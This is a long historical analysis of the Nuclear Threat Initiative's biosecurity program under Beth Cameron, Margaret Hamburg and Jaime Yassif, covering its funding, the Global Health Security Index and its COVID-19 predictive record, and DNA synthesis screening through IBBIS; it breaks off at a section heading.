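# The Nuclear Threat Initiative's biological program from Beth Cameron to Jaime Yassif

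## NTI's biological work before 2018 and the idea of a global catastrophic biological risk

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a nonprofit organization in Washington that works to prevent catastrophic attacks with nuclear, biological, chemical, radiological and cyber weapons. Sam Nunn, a former US senator, and Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, set it up in 2001. It has had a biological program from the beginning. That program, now called NTI | bio, works on pandemic preparedness, the safe use of biotechnology and international arrangements against biological weapons.

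Beth Cameron took charge of the program in March 2017. Margaret Hamburg, its first head, returned as interim leader in early 2021. Jaime Yassif succeeded her and stayed until the end of 2025, and Jake Jordan took over in March 2026. Over those nine years the program shifted its focus from countries' readiness for outbreaks to the worst biological disasters, and then to artificial intelligence in biology. The leaders may have caused the change, or Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the program's main known funder, may have. Biotechnology may also have been advancing so fast that any competent program would have made the same shift. Knowing what NTI already worried about before Cameron arrived helps in judging between these explanations.

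### Why a nuclear organization took on biology

In the Senate, Nunn had co-sponsored the Nunn–Lugar program, formally Cooperative Threat Reduction, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. That work also taught him about biological weapons. In an interview that NTI (2021) published for its twentieth anniversary, Hamburg recalled that Nunn knew how large some Soviet biological weapons programs had been, and that they had probably not all ended. He also understood that biology was changing, and that small groups, including terrorists, might soon be able to obtain and manipulate biological agents.

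This worry was about technology, and Hamburg dated it to sixteen years before Cameron's appointment. She was writing two decades later for NTI's own anniversary series, so hindsight may have made her memory of it more definite. But Nunn voiced similar concerns publicly well before 2017. He told a 2007 health summit in Seattle that bioterrorism would be "an equal threat to nuclear terrorism" in the years ahead, as later quoted by Katherine Budeski, an NTI intern.

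Specialists outside NTI had been arguing about the misuse of new biology for years before Cameron and Yassif entered the field. In 2004 the National Academies published a study, usually known as the Fink Report, on dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but produces results that could also help someone do harm. The same year, the US government decided to create the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

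Hamburg, a physician, had come to the subject from public health. She watched the HIV/AIDS pandemic unfold during her medical training and worked on treatments for it. She was New York City's health commissioner when terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and she said she began to learn about biological terrorism and other countries' weapons programs at that time.

She, Nunn and Turner settled on a broad remit that also covered "mother nature as a terrorist". She reasoned that many of the systems that detect an outbreak, respond to it and prepare for the next one are the same whether the germ came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an enemy, and that an outbreak of any origin could be catastrophic.

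Hamburg's argument is good, but it applies to detection, response and preparedness much better than to prevention. People cause laboratory accidents and attacks, and rules about research might influence those people beforehand, but such rules do nothing about a virus that jumps from a wild animal to a farmer. An organization guided only by this argument would build surveillance networks and leave the oversight of research to others.

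Hamburg's two main examples of NTI's early work were about surveillance and response. One was the Middle East Consortium on Infectious Disease Surveillance, in which countries in constant tension agreed to coordinate against infectious disease. The hope was that people with good reason to distrust each other would come to rely on each other, reducing the risk of conflict as well as disease.

The other was a fund at the World Health Organization (WHO). Hamburg said WHO had so little ready money that it had to "pass the hat" before sending a team to investigate an outbreak. Delay makes the source harder to find and the spread harder to stop. NTI helped create a revolving fund, which pays out immediately and is then topped up for the next emergency. NTI also helped launch Connecting Organizations for Regional Disease Surveillance, which continued the cross-border approach.

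Hamburg called the Middle East consortium "enormously successful" and said that the WHO fund had grown and turned over many times. But she was describing her own program in NTI's own publication, and she gave no sums, no list of outbreaks and no comparison with what WHO or the region's governments might have done without NTI. Her account is therefore much better evidence of what NTI was trying to do than of what it achieved. She left in 2009 to run the US Food and Drug Administration.

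### Beth Cameron and the Global Health Security Agenda

Cameron had a doctorate in biology and a background in cancer research, but she had spent most of her career in government. According to her NTI staff biography, *Beth Cameron, PhD*, she worked from 2003 to 2010 on the State Department's programs to reduce weapons threats abroad. From 2010 to 2013 she directed the Defense Department's Cooperative Threat Reduction office and oversaw the program's expansion into new regions. The program is named for Nunn, who later hired her.

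She then moved to the White House National Security Council, where she helped develop and launch the Global Health Security Agenda. The Agenda, which began in February 2014, is a voluntary partnership of countries, international organizations and nongovernmental groups that work to stop outbreaks before they spread. It set eleven targets, in areas including immunization, laboratory networks, emergency operations centers and the safe handling of pathogens.

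The West African Ebola epidemic brought the effort money and urgency. Cameron served on the White House Ebola task force from its start in 2014. She told Mimi Hall, NTI's vice president for communications, that the United States had put $1 billion into the Agenda, and that this had spurred G7 leaders to promise help to 76 countries and regions.

Some support for the Agenda's value comes from outside NTI. *Protecting the Nation from Health Security Threats* reports that after the Agenda's launch, countries began for the first time to share information about their epidemic planning through open external evaluations. In a talk at a National Academies meeting in September 2017, Cameron reported that 33 countries had published an evaluation (Cameron 2017, *CTR and Health Security in an Era of Changing Biorisk*). On the biosafety and biosecurity measures, scored from 1 to 5, only three countries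 scored above 3, and 22 scored 2 or below.

When NTI announced her appointment, it said she would oversee the development of a Global Health Security Index, a public scoring of countries' readiness for outbreaks, and handle work on the national security risks of emerging biotechnology. The Index followed from her work at the White House. The biotechnology work addressed the part of prevention that disease surveillance does not cover.

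About a month into the job, Cameron told Hall that she wanted to work closely with the companies developing the new technologies. She also repeated Hamburg's founding premise almost unchanged, saying that the capabilities needed against natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks were "virtually the same".

All this happened before Yassif joined NTI, so Yassif cannot have started the program's interest in biotechnology. Open Philanthropy, the funder, is harder to rule out because it was already one of NTI's partners on the Index when Cameron arrived.

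### What counts as a global catastrophic biological risk

In the summer of 2017, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first working definition of a global catastrophic biological risk, or GCBR, an idea that would later organize much of NTI's work. The article appeared in the journal *Health Security* with ten short commentaries by other experts. Tom Inglesby, the center's director, told ContagionLive that many people in the profession had recognized such risks "in some way" but had never named them (*A Global Catastrophic Biologic Risk By Any Other Name*, 2017).

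*Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Schoch-Spana, Cicero, Adalja and colleagues, 2017) defined GCBRs as events in which biological agents, whether natural, escaped from a laboratory or deliberately released, could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector could not control even together. Left unchecked, such an event would cause great suffering and loss of life, and lasting damage to governments, economies, international relations, social stability or global security.

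Schoch-Spana and colleagues deliberately set no minimum number of deaths in their definition of a global catastrophic biological risk, because they thought a biological event could wreck societies without mass casualties, for example by damaging human fertility across the world. Earlier writers had defined global catastrophic risks in general as events that might kill tens to hundreds of millions of people, change humanity's long-term course or cause human extinction.

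The definition becomes clearer when applied to real cases, although it does not always give a clean answer:

| Event | Judgment of Schoch-Spana and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 2009 H1N1 influenza | Not a GCBR. It killed an estimated 284,000 people but did no lasting damage to society. |
| 1918 influenza | Like a GCBR in several ways, with 20 to 50 million deaths, but its effects on governments and economies did not last. |
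| HIV/AIDS | Depends on the time and place. Richer countries largely contained it, while in parts of sub-Saharan Africa it reshaped society. |
| Large anthrax attack on a city | Probably not. The country would change profoundly, but a lasting effect on humanity is unclear. |
| Return of smallpox | Potentially, depending on vaccine supply and the speed of the response. |

The standard is demanding, since even the deadliest influenza pandemic on record doesn't clearly meet it. It also changes over time, because whether an event is beyond control depends on the world's capacity to control it. Palmer, Tiu and colleagues pointed out in *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, one of the ten commentaries, that weak public health systems could turn an otherwise manageable outbreak into a GCBR. Anyone who accepts this has good reason to keep building laboratories and training epidemiologists,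 as the Global Health Security Agenda was doing.

Palmer and colleagues agreed that deaths alone should not determine what counts as a global catastrophic biological risk, but they objected to the word "sudden". A série of smaller events might add up to a catastrophe, and so might slow harm to a population's health or genes. The objection seems right, since the harm in Schoch-Spana and colleagues' own fertility example might well go unnoticed for years.

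Open Philanthropy supported both the center's work on GCBRs and NTI's new Index from the start. It describes a three-year, $16 million grant to the center that was partly for work on catastrophic pandemics. This funding does not mean that Open Philanthropy invented the definition, and the Hopkins article does not use the fixed death counts that some other definitions relied on.

### Cameron's and Yassif's commentaries

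Cameron and Yassif each wrote one of the ten commentaries. Cameron was already running NTI's program, which she had joined a few months before writing *Emerging and Converging Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2017). Yassif, who would run the program several years later, was then Open Philanthropy's program officer for biosecurity.

Cameron had in mind a fast-spreading, highly lethal and politically destabilizing outbreak. In *New Analysis*, NTI's notice of the commentary, she called influenza, MERS, Ebola and Zika wake-up calls. She said that changes in society were making a rapidly spreading agent more dangerous and that the world was largely unprepared for one. The Hopkins center quoted her on an airborne pandemic with high mortality. She gave no death toll in either passage and did not rank engineered pathogens above natural ones, and the wake-up calls she listed were all natural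 outbreaks.

Yassif (2017), in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, was more specific about scale. According to an AI-generated abstract of the commentary, she focused on pandemics that could kill more than 100 million people and on organisms or molecules that could cause widespread harm to fertility. Such an abstract is weak evidence for an exact number, but the figure is within the range that earlier writers had used for global catastrophes, and the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch used 100 million deaths as his example in the same set of commentaries.

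The evidence for how Yassif ranked the dangers is firmer, because the Hopkins center quoted her directly. She wrote that novel pathogens, especially those that people might engineer in the coming decades, posed "a particularly acute global catastrophic risk". She wanted tools and systems suited specifically to that danger. The abstract mentions diagnostics and broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that work against many viruses and so might work against a new one.

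Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, made the boldest argument in the issue for concentrating on extreme risks, even though ordinary epidemics are far more common. They reasoned that because human extinction would prevent all future generations from living, even a small reduction in a small chance of it could be worth a great deal. By their rough estimates, reducing this risk could be more cost-effective than work on smaller risks, though they admitted that the uncertainties were massive. The paper offers little to persuade readers who distrust multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes.

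Cameron's and Yassif's approaches differ mainly over how much ordinary preparedness helps against the worst outbreaks. If the same capabilities work against every kind of outbreak, better laboratories and disease reporting also protect against the worst case. But Schoch-Spana and colleagues expected GCBRs to be novel and to resist existing drugs and vaccines. A well-run health system might detect such a disease promptly and still have no treatment for it.

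NTI later described GCBRs in more extreme terms. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023), written at NTI, defined them as events that could severely damage human civilization and potentially jeopardize "its long-term survival". The Hopkins definition does not mention civilization's survival.

Like Yassif, Cameron cared about engineered threats, not only traditional public health. Her September 2017 slides open with two quotations, one from the US health secretary on stopping outbreaks of every origin and one from Bill Gates on a terrorist using genetic engineering to make a synthetic smallpox virus. She pointed out that the external evaluations of countries barely touched on the oversight of dual-use research. She also argued that no national or global framework existed for dealing with the security risks of new biotechnologies as they emerged.

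Her proposals were mostly about norms and incentives. She suggested a global council of innovators, a seal of approval for laboratories that followed a code of conduct, and a fund for safer technology. Scientific journals might adopt new rules on risky research, and large collaborations might admit only those who accepted the new norms. She also suggested tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. Many of these ideas had a question mark after them on the slides, and she left open who would set the norms and settle disputes about them.

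## Beth Cameron's program, Open Philanthropy's grants and Jaime Yassif's arrival, 2017 to January 2021

A month after Cameron showed those slides, Open Philanthropy granted her program $6 million over three years. Yassif examined the proposal as Open Philanthropy's grant investigator. She met several times with Cameron and with Deborah Rosenblum, NTI's executive vice president, and commented on NTI's budget and project plans.

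According to Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support*, about $2.1 million would pay for staff time, $2.65 million for direct project costs and $500,000 for overhead. NTI could spend the other $750,000 on new ideas as they came up. The planned projects were biosecurity work in China, international norms for dual-use research, and new approaches to biosurveillance (monitoring for signs of disease).

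Open Philanthropy admired NTI's record in nuclear security and its ability to make progress with foreign governments. Yassif had "particular confidence" in Cameron. Open Philanthropy's main worry was that hiring or projects might run late, because NTI's plans were ambitious and required more staff.

Open Philanthropy forecast "a moderate level of engagement with GCR [global catastrophic risk] concepts". NTI seemed open to the subject, and some of its older work on mass-fatality attacks was relevant, but Open Philanthropy did not expect NTI to share its degree of focus.

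This forecast is useful evidence about how Open Philanthropy and NTI influenced each other, because Open Philanthropy made it before anyone knew how the program would turn out. It suggests that the funder wanted more work on catastrophic risk than NTI was then doing, and was willing to pay for a good deal of other work to get some. Open Philanthropy also thought NTI was unlikely to find substantial general support for biosecurity elsewhere. If that was right, the funder's preferences would have had a lot of influence on NTI.

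### The grants and the other funders

Open Philanthropy made at least eight grants to the program between 2017 and 2023:

| Date | Amount | Main purpose | Grant investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | $476,859 | Planning the Global Health Security (GHS) Index | Not named |
| October 2017 | $6,000,000 | Biosecurity program | Jaime Yassif |
| July 2018 | $3,556,773 | Creating the GHS Index | Jaime Yassif |
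| November 2018 | $1,904,942 | Reducing GCBRs | Claire Zabel |
| February 2020 | $8,000,000 | GCBRs, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | Andrew Snyder-Beattie |
| May 2020 | $500,000 | COVID-19 work | Jacob Trefethen and Andrew Snyder-Beattie |
| 2021 | $1,250,000 | Reducing GCBRs | Not named |
| 2023 | $7,831,500 | Reducing GCBRs, including safeguards on gene synthesis | Not named |
| **Total** | **$29,520,074** | | |

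The total is slightly uncertain because Open Philanthropy lists the February 2020 grant at $8,000,000, while Good Ventures, a foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists it at $7,000,045. Both note that the amount changed in August 2020 and January 2021, so one figure may be outdated. The lower figure gives a total of $28,520,119. The 2023 grant is the latest known. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* puts the funder's biosecurity giving at more than $260 million across more than 140 grants, so NTI received roughly a ninth of it.

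About $20.4 million of this money came before Cameron left in January 2021. The first three grants paid for a country scorecard and for a broad program. From November 2018, Open Philanthropy mentioned global catastrophic biological risks in its description of every grant except the one for COVID-19, and it described the 2021 grant entirely in those terms. Snyder-Beattie, who investigated the largest grant, co-wrote the 2017 paper about extinction risk with Millett. The grant descriptions are better evidence of what Open Philanthropy wanted than of what NTI's staff worked on.

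The program had other donors, though the known sums are much smaller. The Robertson Foundation, set up by the investor Julian Robertson and his family, helped pay for planning the Index, according to NTI. The Gates Foundation gave NTI $250,000 toward the same project. Much later, OpenAI chose NTI as one of 14 organizations to share $1 million in grants, but Scientific American could not establish NTI's share for its article *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to*.

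### Yassif's move from the funder to NTI

Yassif had a doctorate in biophysics, and her career had overlapped with Cameron's. As a science adviser at the Defense Department, she had worked on oversight of the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, and during the same period she worked on the Global Health Security Agenda at the health department. According to *Jaime M. Yassif, Ph.D* (2021), a biography on the website of Congress, she helped lay the groundwork for the external evaluations of countries that Cameron later cited. She had also worked with NTI and with the disease surveillance network it helped launch. Open Philanthropy's *New Team Members* introduced her as the program officer leading its biosecurity work.

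Cameron and Yassif had both worked on the same two government programs before one was in a position to fund the other. Some of what looks like a funder's influence on a grantee may therefore just be agreement between two people with similar training.

NTI's biography *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD* credits Yassif with recommending and managing about $40 million in biosecurity grants to many organizations while she was at Open Philanthropy. The grants supported new programs at several think tanks, training for future biosecurity leaders, work in China and India, a tabletop exercise called Clade X, and the GHS Index. The two grants to NTI that name her as investigator total about $9.6 million, a little under a quarter of the $40 million. The biography also says the grants "rebuilt the field", a large claim from an organization that employed her as a vice president.

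Yassif was still at Open Philanthropy in July 2018, when she investigated the second Index grant. That year her colleague Claire Zabel told a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, that she spent about half her time on biosecurity. Zabel defined the risks that concerned her as those that could "derail or destroy human civilization in the long-term". This was close to the wording NTI would use in 2023, and more extreme than the Hopkins definition. She acknowledged that many people in biosecurity feared such speculative concerns would draw money away from people suffering now, and she thought this fear was reasonable.

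In November 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended $1.9 million over three years for NTI projects to reduce global catastrophic biological risks, with Zabel as the investigator. The projects included strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no inspection system, and using international dialogues to reduce biological threats from states. NTI announced the grant together with the hiring of Yassif, who joined in 2019 as a senior fellow "to implement new projects funded by this grant".

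Yassif therefore left her job as a program officer at Open Philanthropy to run projects it had just funded. Her colleague Zabel handled the grant, perhaps to keep Yassif out of a decision that affected her next job, or simply because Zabel was available. Neither organization explained, in the grant page or the announcement, when Yassif and NTI began discussing a job, whether she helped shape the projects, or whether the grant depended on her taking the post. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program had "largely been in transition" while it waited for a new program officer, but he did not mention where the previous one had gone.

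Yassif had led Open Philanthropy's thinking on catastrophic biology and now worked inside the program, which gave the funder's ideas a more direct route into it than any grant condition could. There is no evidence of anything improper in this. Cameron also argued for the work herself, saying when she welcomed the grant that the world had to "vastly improve" its ability to identify and prevent biological events with dramatic global consequences. By then the forecast of moderate engagement was starting to look too low.

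### Biotechnology and engineered pathogens

Some of the program's work on engineered threats began before Yassif joined. In 2018, Jake Jordan, who would return to lead the program in 2026, set up the Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative (BIRRI) at NTI. It aimed to make new biotechnology safer by working with the companies, funders and publishers involved. Cameron had raised the same problem in her 2017 slides, and Open Philanthropy's $6 million grant also covered norms for dual-use research.

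NTI also looked for new international arrangements. In 2019 its team hosted a meeting on new mechanisms for preventing GCBRs, pictured in Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support (May 2020)*. In 2020 NTI ran a tabletop exercise in Munich on an engineered pathogen. While at NTI, Cameron tried to build international agreement on a new global organization for biosafety and biosecurity, according to Just Security's *Beth Cameron*, and the idea outlasted her time there.

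The COVID-19 pandemic moved the program back toward ordinary public health, at least for a while. In May 2020, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 for work that might include COVID Local, an online tool for local officials, and advocacy for preparedness in low-income countries.

### How the GHS Index scores countries

The GHS Index was the program's most visible project in these years. NTI built it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. Cameron led it with Jennifer Nuzzo of Hopkins and Leo Abruzzese of the Economist Intelligence Unit.

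In February 2017, Open Philanthropy funded the planning stage of an index because it thought a country could score well on the existing voluntary external evaluations and still be unprepared for a pandemic. It hoped that an independent index would withstand political pressure and embarrass governments that neglected preparedness. It was less sure that enough public data existed, or that the index would measure preparedness any better than the evaluations did. After a trial with four countries, Open Philanthropy paid for the full version.

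Researchers for the 2019 edition answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries using open sources, such as data from the World Health Organization and the World Bank. According to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*, the index groups the questions into 34 indicators and the indicators into six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the risk environment, which includes political stability and trust in government. Each country's overall score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted average of its six category scores.

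The average country scored 40.2, and even the 60 high-income countries averaged only 51.9, according to the GHS Index's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). The launch included a call for a United Nations summit on catastrophic biological risks by 2021, so Cameron's most traditional public health project already addressed Open Philanthropy's favorite subject.

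The Index also covered matters that outbreak specialists tended to neglect, such as the oversight of dual-use research. The GHS Index's *United States* lists the average country's score on this as only 1.7 out of 100, alongside the American figures. Cameron had pointed out this gap in 2017, before the Index measured it.

### The Index and COVID-19

The United States came first of 195 countries, scoring 83.5 overall, 98.2 for detection and reporting, and 100 for its laboratories. COVID-19 reached the country a few months later, and Cameron and her co-authors called the US response suboptimal.

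One bad case is not enough to refute an index, so researchers compared the scores with outcomes in many countries. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health* (2020), Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues looked at how quickly countries found their first case and at deaths per million people up to July 1, 2020. Countries with higher scores had somewhat more deaths, with a correlation of 0.31 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In a model that included other factors, the Index did not significantly predict deaths, but the share of the population aged 65 or over did. Each additional percentage point in that share was associated with a death rate about 10 percent higher.

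The same study found that the Index agreed closely with the external evaluations (a correlation of 0.82). This was awkward because Open Philanthropy had paid for the Index hoping it would improve on those evaluations.

Early death counts were a poor test, however. Countries with good laboratories find and report more of their COVID-19 deaths, and rich countries have older populations. The correlation between scores and death rates also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed major European Union countries and the United Kingdom and found that higher scores at first went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55). Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19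 outcomes?*, also objected to studies that relied on cumulative cases and deaths at a single date.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, addressed several of these problems. It covered 177 countries up to September 2021, used estimates that corrected for unreported deaths, and adjusted for age, income, population density and other factors. It examined separately how many people caught the virus and how many of those infected died. Scores on the Index and other preparedness indices had no meaningful association with either. Greater trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections, as was less corruption.

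The best result for the Index came from people close to it. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, had co-authors from NTI and the Gates Foundation, as well as Nuzzo, who had led the project with Cameron. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and adjusted for age as follows:

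Mortality ratio = estimated excess deaths ÷ the deaths expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the US rate.

A ratio of 2 therefore means twice as many deaths as a population of that age would have at American death rates. Across 183 countries, the correlation between the Index and excess deaths was 0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it. When the model also included national income, a score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

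There are good reasons for caution about this result. It disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported deaths. The headline figures also come from the 2021 edition of the Index, published after its makers had learned from the pandemic what they had missed. The team ran a check with the 2019 edition, but a clean test of prediction would have started with those pre-pandemic scores, which Bollyky and colleagues used.

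The risk environment had the strongest correlation with deaths (−0.59), and within it government effectiveness reached −0.60. Emergency response operations had almost no correlation with deaths (−0.03). The Index seems to have tracked deaths most closely where it measured how well a country was run in general.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. Among 59 countries with complete monthly death records, those that scored higher on the 2021 edition of the Index tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers separated advanced economies from emerging ones, the relationship weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years. Their sample leaned toward richer countries and each group was small, so the study could have missed a modest real effect. Geography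 may also matter, since New Zealand researchers writing for PHCC found that the Index predicted outcomes for places that were not islands.

NTI initially replied, in *The U.S. and COVID-19*, that ranking first in the Index had never meant being prepared. The United States ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government. Cameron, Nuzzo and NTI's Jessica Bell developed the argument in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2020. According to NTI's summary of their article, the Index "did not anticipate an inadequate response" by high-scoring countries, and the next edition should consider national testing strategies, medical supply chains and political leadership.

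The point about trust was good, and Bollyky and colleagues' findings later supported it, but the reply doesn't justify the ranking. If a government can't make use of excellent laboratories because its citizens distrust it, a formula that adds up separate scores will overrate that government, even if it scores trust at zero. The 2019 edition was a poor forecast of which countries would cope with COVID-19, though the Index remains useful as a list of gaps, which was one of its original purposes.

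### Cameron's return to the White House

In January 2021 Joe Biden's transition team named Cameron senior director for global health security and biodefense at the National Security Council, a post she had held before joining NTI. The Trump administration had cut the post in 2018, City AM's *Biden names national security official to oversee global health security* reported. NTI's leaders wrote in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Joan Rohlfing* that her task was to rebuild the council's Office of Global Health Security and Biodefense. They praised her for building a program and team quickly, and named the Index and BIRRI among the program's achievements.

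Cameron helped coordinate the administration's international COVID-19 strategy, then left in 2022 to split her time between Brown University and the US Agency for International Development, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *National Security Council and White House Pandemic Preparedness Leader to Join Brown* (2022). CSIS's *Elizabeth "Beth" Cameron* lists her as a professor of the practice at Brown and a senior adviser to its Pandemic Center.

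## Margaret Hamburg's interim term, Yassif's promotion and new biosecurity institutions, 2021 to 2024

When Cameron left for the White House, NTI brought back Hamburg, a board member since 2017, as interim vice president in February 2021. Yassif took over about a year later, though short accounts of the program sometimes have her succeeding Cameron directly. She was still a senior fellow when she testified to Congress on December 8, 2021.

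Early in 2022 NTI promoted Yassif to senior director and lead scientist, in an announcement that also welcomed two people starting on February 1. *Closing the gap* (Kane and Yassif, 2022), an article dated April 25, lists her as vice president, so NTI appointed her to that post between roughly late January and April 25.

The job description in NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs* now put catastrophic risk first. Yassif was to direct the program's efforts against GCBRs, improve biosecurity and pandemic readiness, and "build accountability" for countries' progress on health security.

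In May 2021, a few months into Hamburg's term and before Yassif's promotion, NTI gathered experts to plan a new international biosecurity organization. In July it held a workshop on investigating outbreaks of unknown origin. Both ideas dated from Cameron's time, and Hamburg, whose background was in public health, kept them going, which suggests that the program's direction did not simply change with its leader. But Yassif was already running much of this work as a senior fellow, so her influence began well before her title changed.

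### Yassif's strategy

In late 2021 Yassif told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with many effective altruists in its audience, that she still considered engineered pathogens more likely than natural ones to cause a global catastrophe. She said nobody had enough evidence to be certain. Her team was "primarily focused" on deliberate and accidental releases.

The strategy had two parts. "Constraining capabilities" addressed the risks from terrorists and other non-state groups, and from catastrophic laboratory accidents, by working with everyone researchers depend on, including funders, DNA suppliers and journals. "Shaping intent" aimed to persuade states that biological weapons were not worth having, since outsiders cannot stop a determined government from buying equipment and hiring scientists.

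Yassif saw several reasons why a government might want biological weapons. It might fear that a rival already had a program, or it might expect to use a weapon secretly and escape blame. Scientists and officials seeking funding might also drift into prohibited work without a decision from national leaders. More openness about research would reduce the fear of rival programs, and better investigations would make a secret attack riskier.

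She also wanted states to face consequences for violations, but this was the least developed part of her plan. When Wiblin asked whether anyone had a political or legal agenda for punishing violators, she answered, "Not at the moment." She pointed out, however, that suspicion alone can damage a country's reputation.

She worked on prevention because other people were already doing good work on detection and response, and she thought her time would achieve more in a neglected area. She supported a plan by Andy Weber, her former boss at the Defense Department, to spread DNA sequencing around the world and rapidly develop mRNA vaccines against any new disease. She objected only to relying on it, because any system can fail.

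This led to what she called a layered defense, in which many imperfect measures add up. Wiblin suggested that each measure might cut the risk by 30 to 50 percent. If five measures worked independently, the share of the original risk left over would be:

- with a 50 percent cut each: 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03, or 3 percent
- with a 30 percent cut each: 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, or 17 percent

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, but a person skilled enough to get past one is more likely than most to get past the next, so the real benefit would be smaller. The 30 to 50 percent is also a guess. Even so, the calculation shows why an imperfect measure can be worth having.

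Yassif disagreed here with some effective altruists, who she said liked to look for one intervention a hundred or a thousand times better than the others. There is a good case for doing so, because money and skilled people are scarce, and dividing them among ten measures wastes most of both if one is that much better. Technical fixes also appeal because an inventor doesn't need to build a coalition of governments, and Yassif felt that appeal herself. Some effective altruists also considered states a greater danger than terrorists, which would make controls on what terrorists can buy less important.

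She replied that it was very hard to know in advance which measure would work best, that both kinds of attacker were dangerous, and that technology could not remove the need to change institutions. Spreading the effort seems sensible while estimates of each measure's effect remain guesses. The disagreement was narrower than it sounds, because she also ranked measures and would start with DNA synthesis screening, funders and publishers if she could have only a few.

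Yassif set priorities by finding the biggest gaps and addressing those first, an approach she traced to a conversation at Open Philanthropy, NTI's main funder. Some of the strategy she brought to NTI had therefore taken shape there.

### DNA synthesis screening and the founding of IBBIS

Biologists routinely order DNA over the internet and receive it by mail a few days later. The company that makes it can check whether the order contains part of a dangerous pathogen, and whether the customer is who they claim to be. Five large providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the American engineering-biology consortium EBRC. The group had since grown to 23 members. Before joining, a company had to show that it could screen orders and customers, but nobody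 was required to test it again.

Yassif told 80,000 Hours that companies with perhaps 80 percent of the global market screened their orders. This was the best estimate she had heard, but she stressed that nobody really knew. Screening cost money and the law did not require it, so a company that skipped it could undercut its competitors.

To make screening cheaper and faster, NTI built a shared tool, the Common Mechanism, with the World Economic Forum and a group of experts from industry, universities and government. Any provider in the world can use it. NTI's original proposal cites web pages accessed in October 2018, so the idea goes back to BIRRI's first year, before Yassif joined the staff. The software checks the DNA sequence in an order, and written guidelines help the provider check the customer. NTI also planned to have the tool built into benchtop synthesizers, machines that make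 DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

One objection to screening is that a malicious customer will go to a company that does not screen. Yassif said that such a company would soon become known, that governments would put pressure on it, and that it could not survive by selling to criminals. Intelligence agencies would also have far fewer customers to watch. This argument is persuasive if only one such company is left, but much less so when a fifth of the market is unscreened, because those companies may just be saving money and nearly all their customers will be honest researchers.

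The tool needed a permanent home. Yassif wanted an independent nonprofit that could keep pace with industry while working closely enough with the World Health Organization and the United Nations to have legitimacy. Government oversight was rare. NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science* cites the Global Health Security Index's finding that 94 percent of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research.

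Yassif hoped to launch the new body, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), by the end of 2022. NTI launched it more than a year later, on February 15, 2024, at an event alongside the Munich Security Conference. IBBIS is headquartered in Geneva. Its advisory group at the launch included 13 people from 12 countries, among them China, India and Pakistan. NTI raised the money for IBBIS's first operating costs from philanthropists and expected it to move beyond DNA synthesis within three years.

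Piers Millett became the first executive director. He had been deputy head of the small unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Founders Pledge's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science*, a recommendation to donors. He had also co-written the 2017 extinction-risk paper with Snyder-Beattie, who was helping to direct the main funder's money while Millett ran the organization that NTI had created.

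IBBIS now distributes the Common Mechanism as free, open-source software. In 2026 it sought between $206,000 and $420,500 to fund another year of development, according to its *Continued development of Commec*. The sum is modest for a tool intended for a worldwide industry, and the appeal shows that the software still depends on donations.

Much screening work remains. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the grantmaker Sentinel Bio, sets a goal for more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. This is consistent with Yassif's 80 percent, which was a share of the market, because a few large companies can make most of the world's synthetic DNA while many small ones check little or nothing.

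### Government rules on DNA screening

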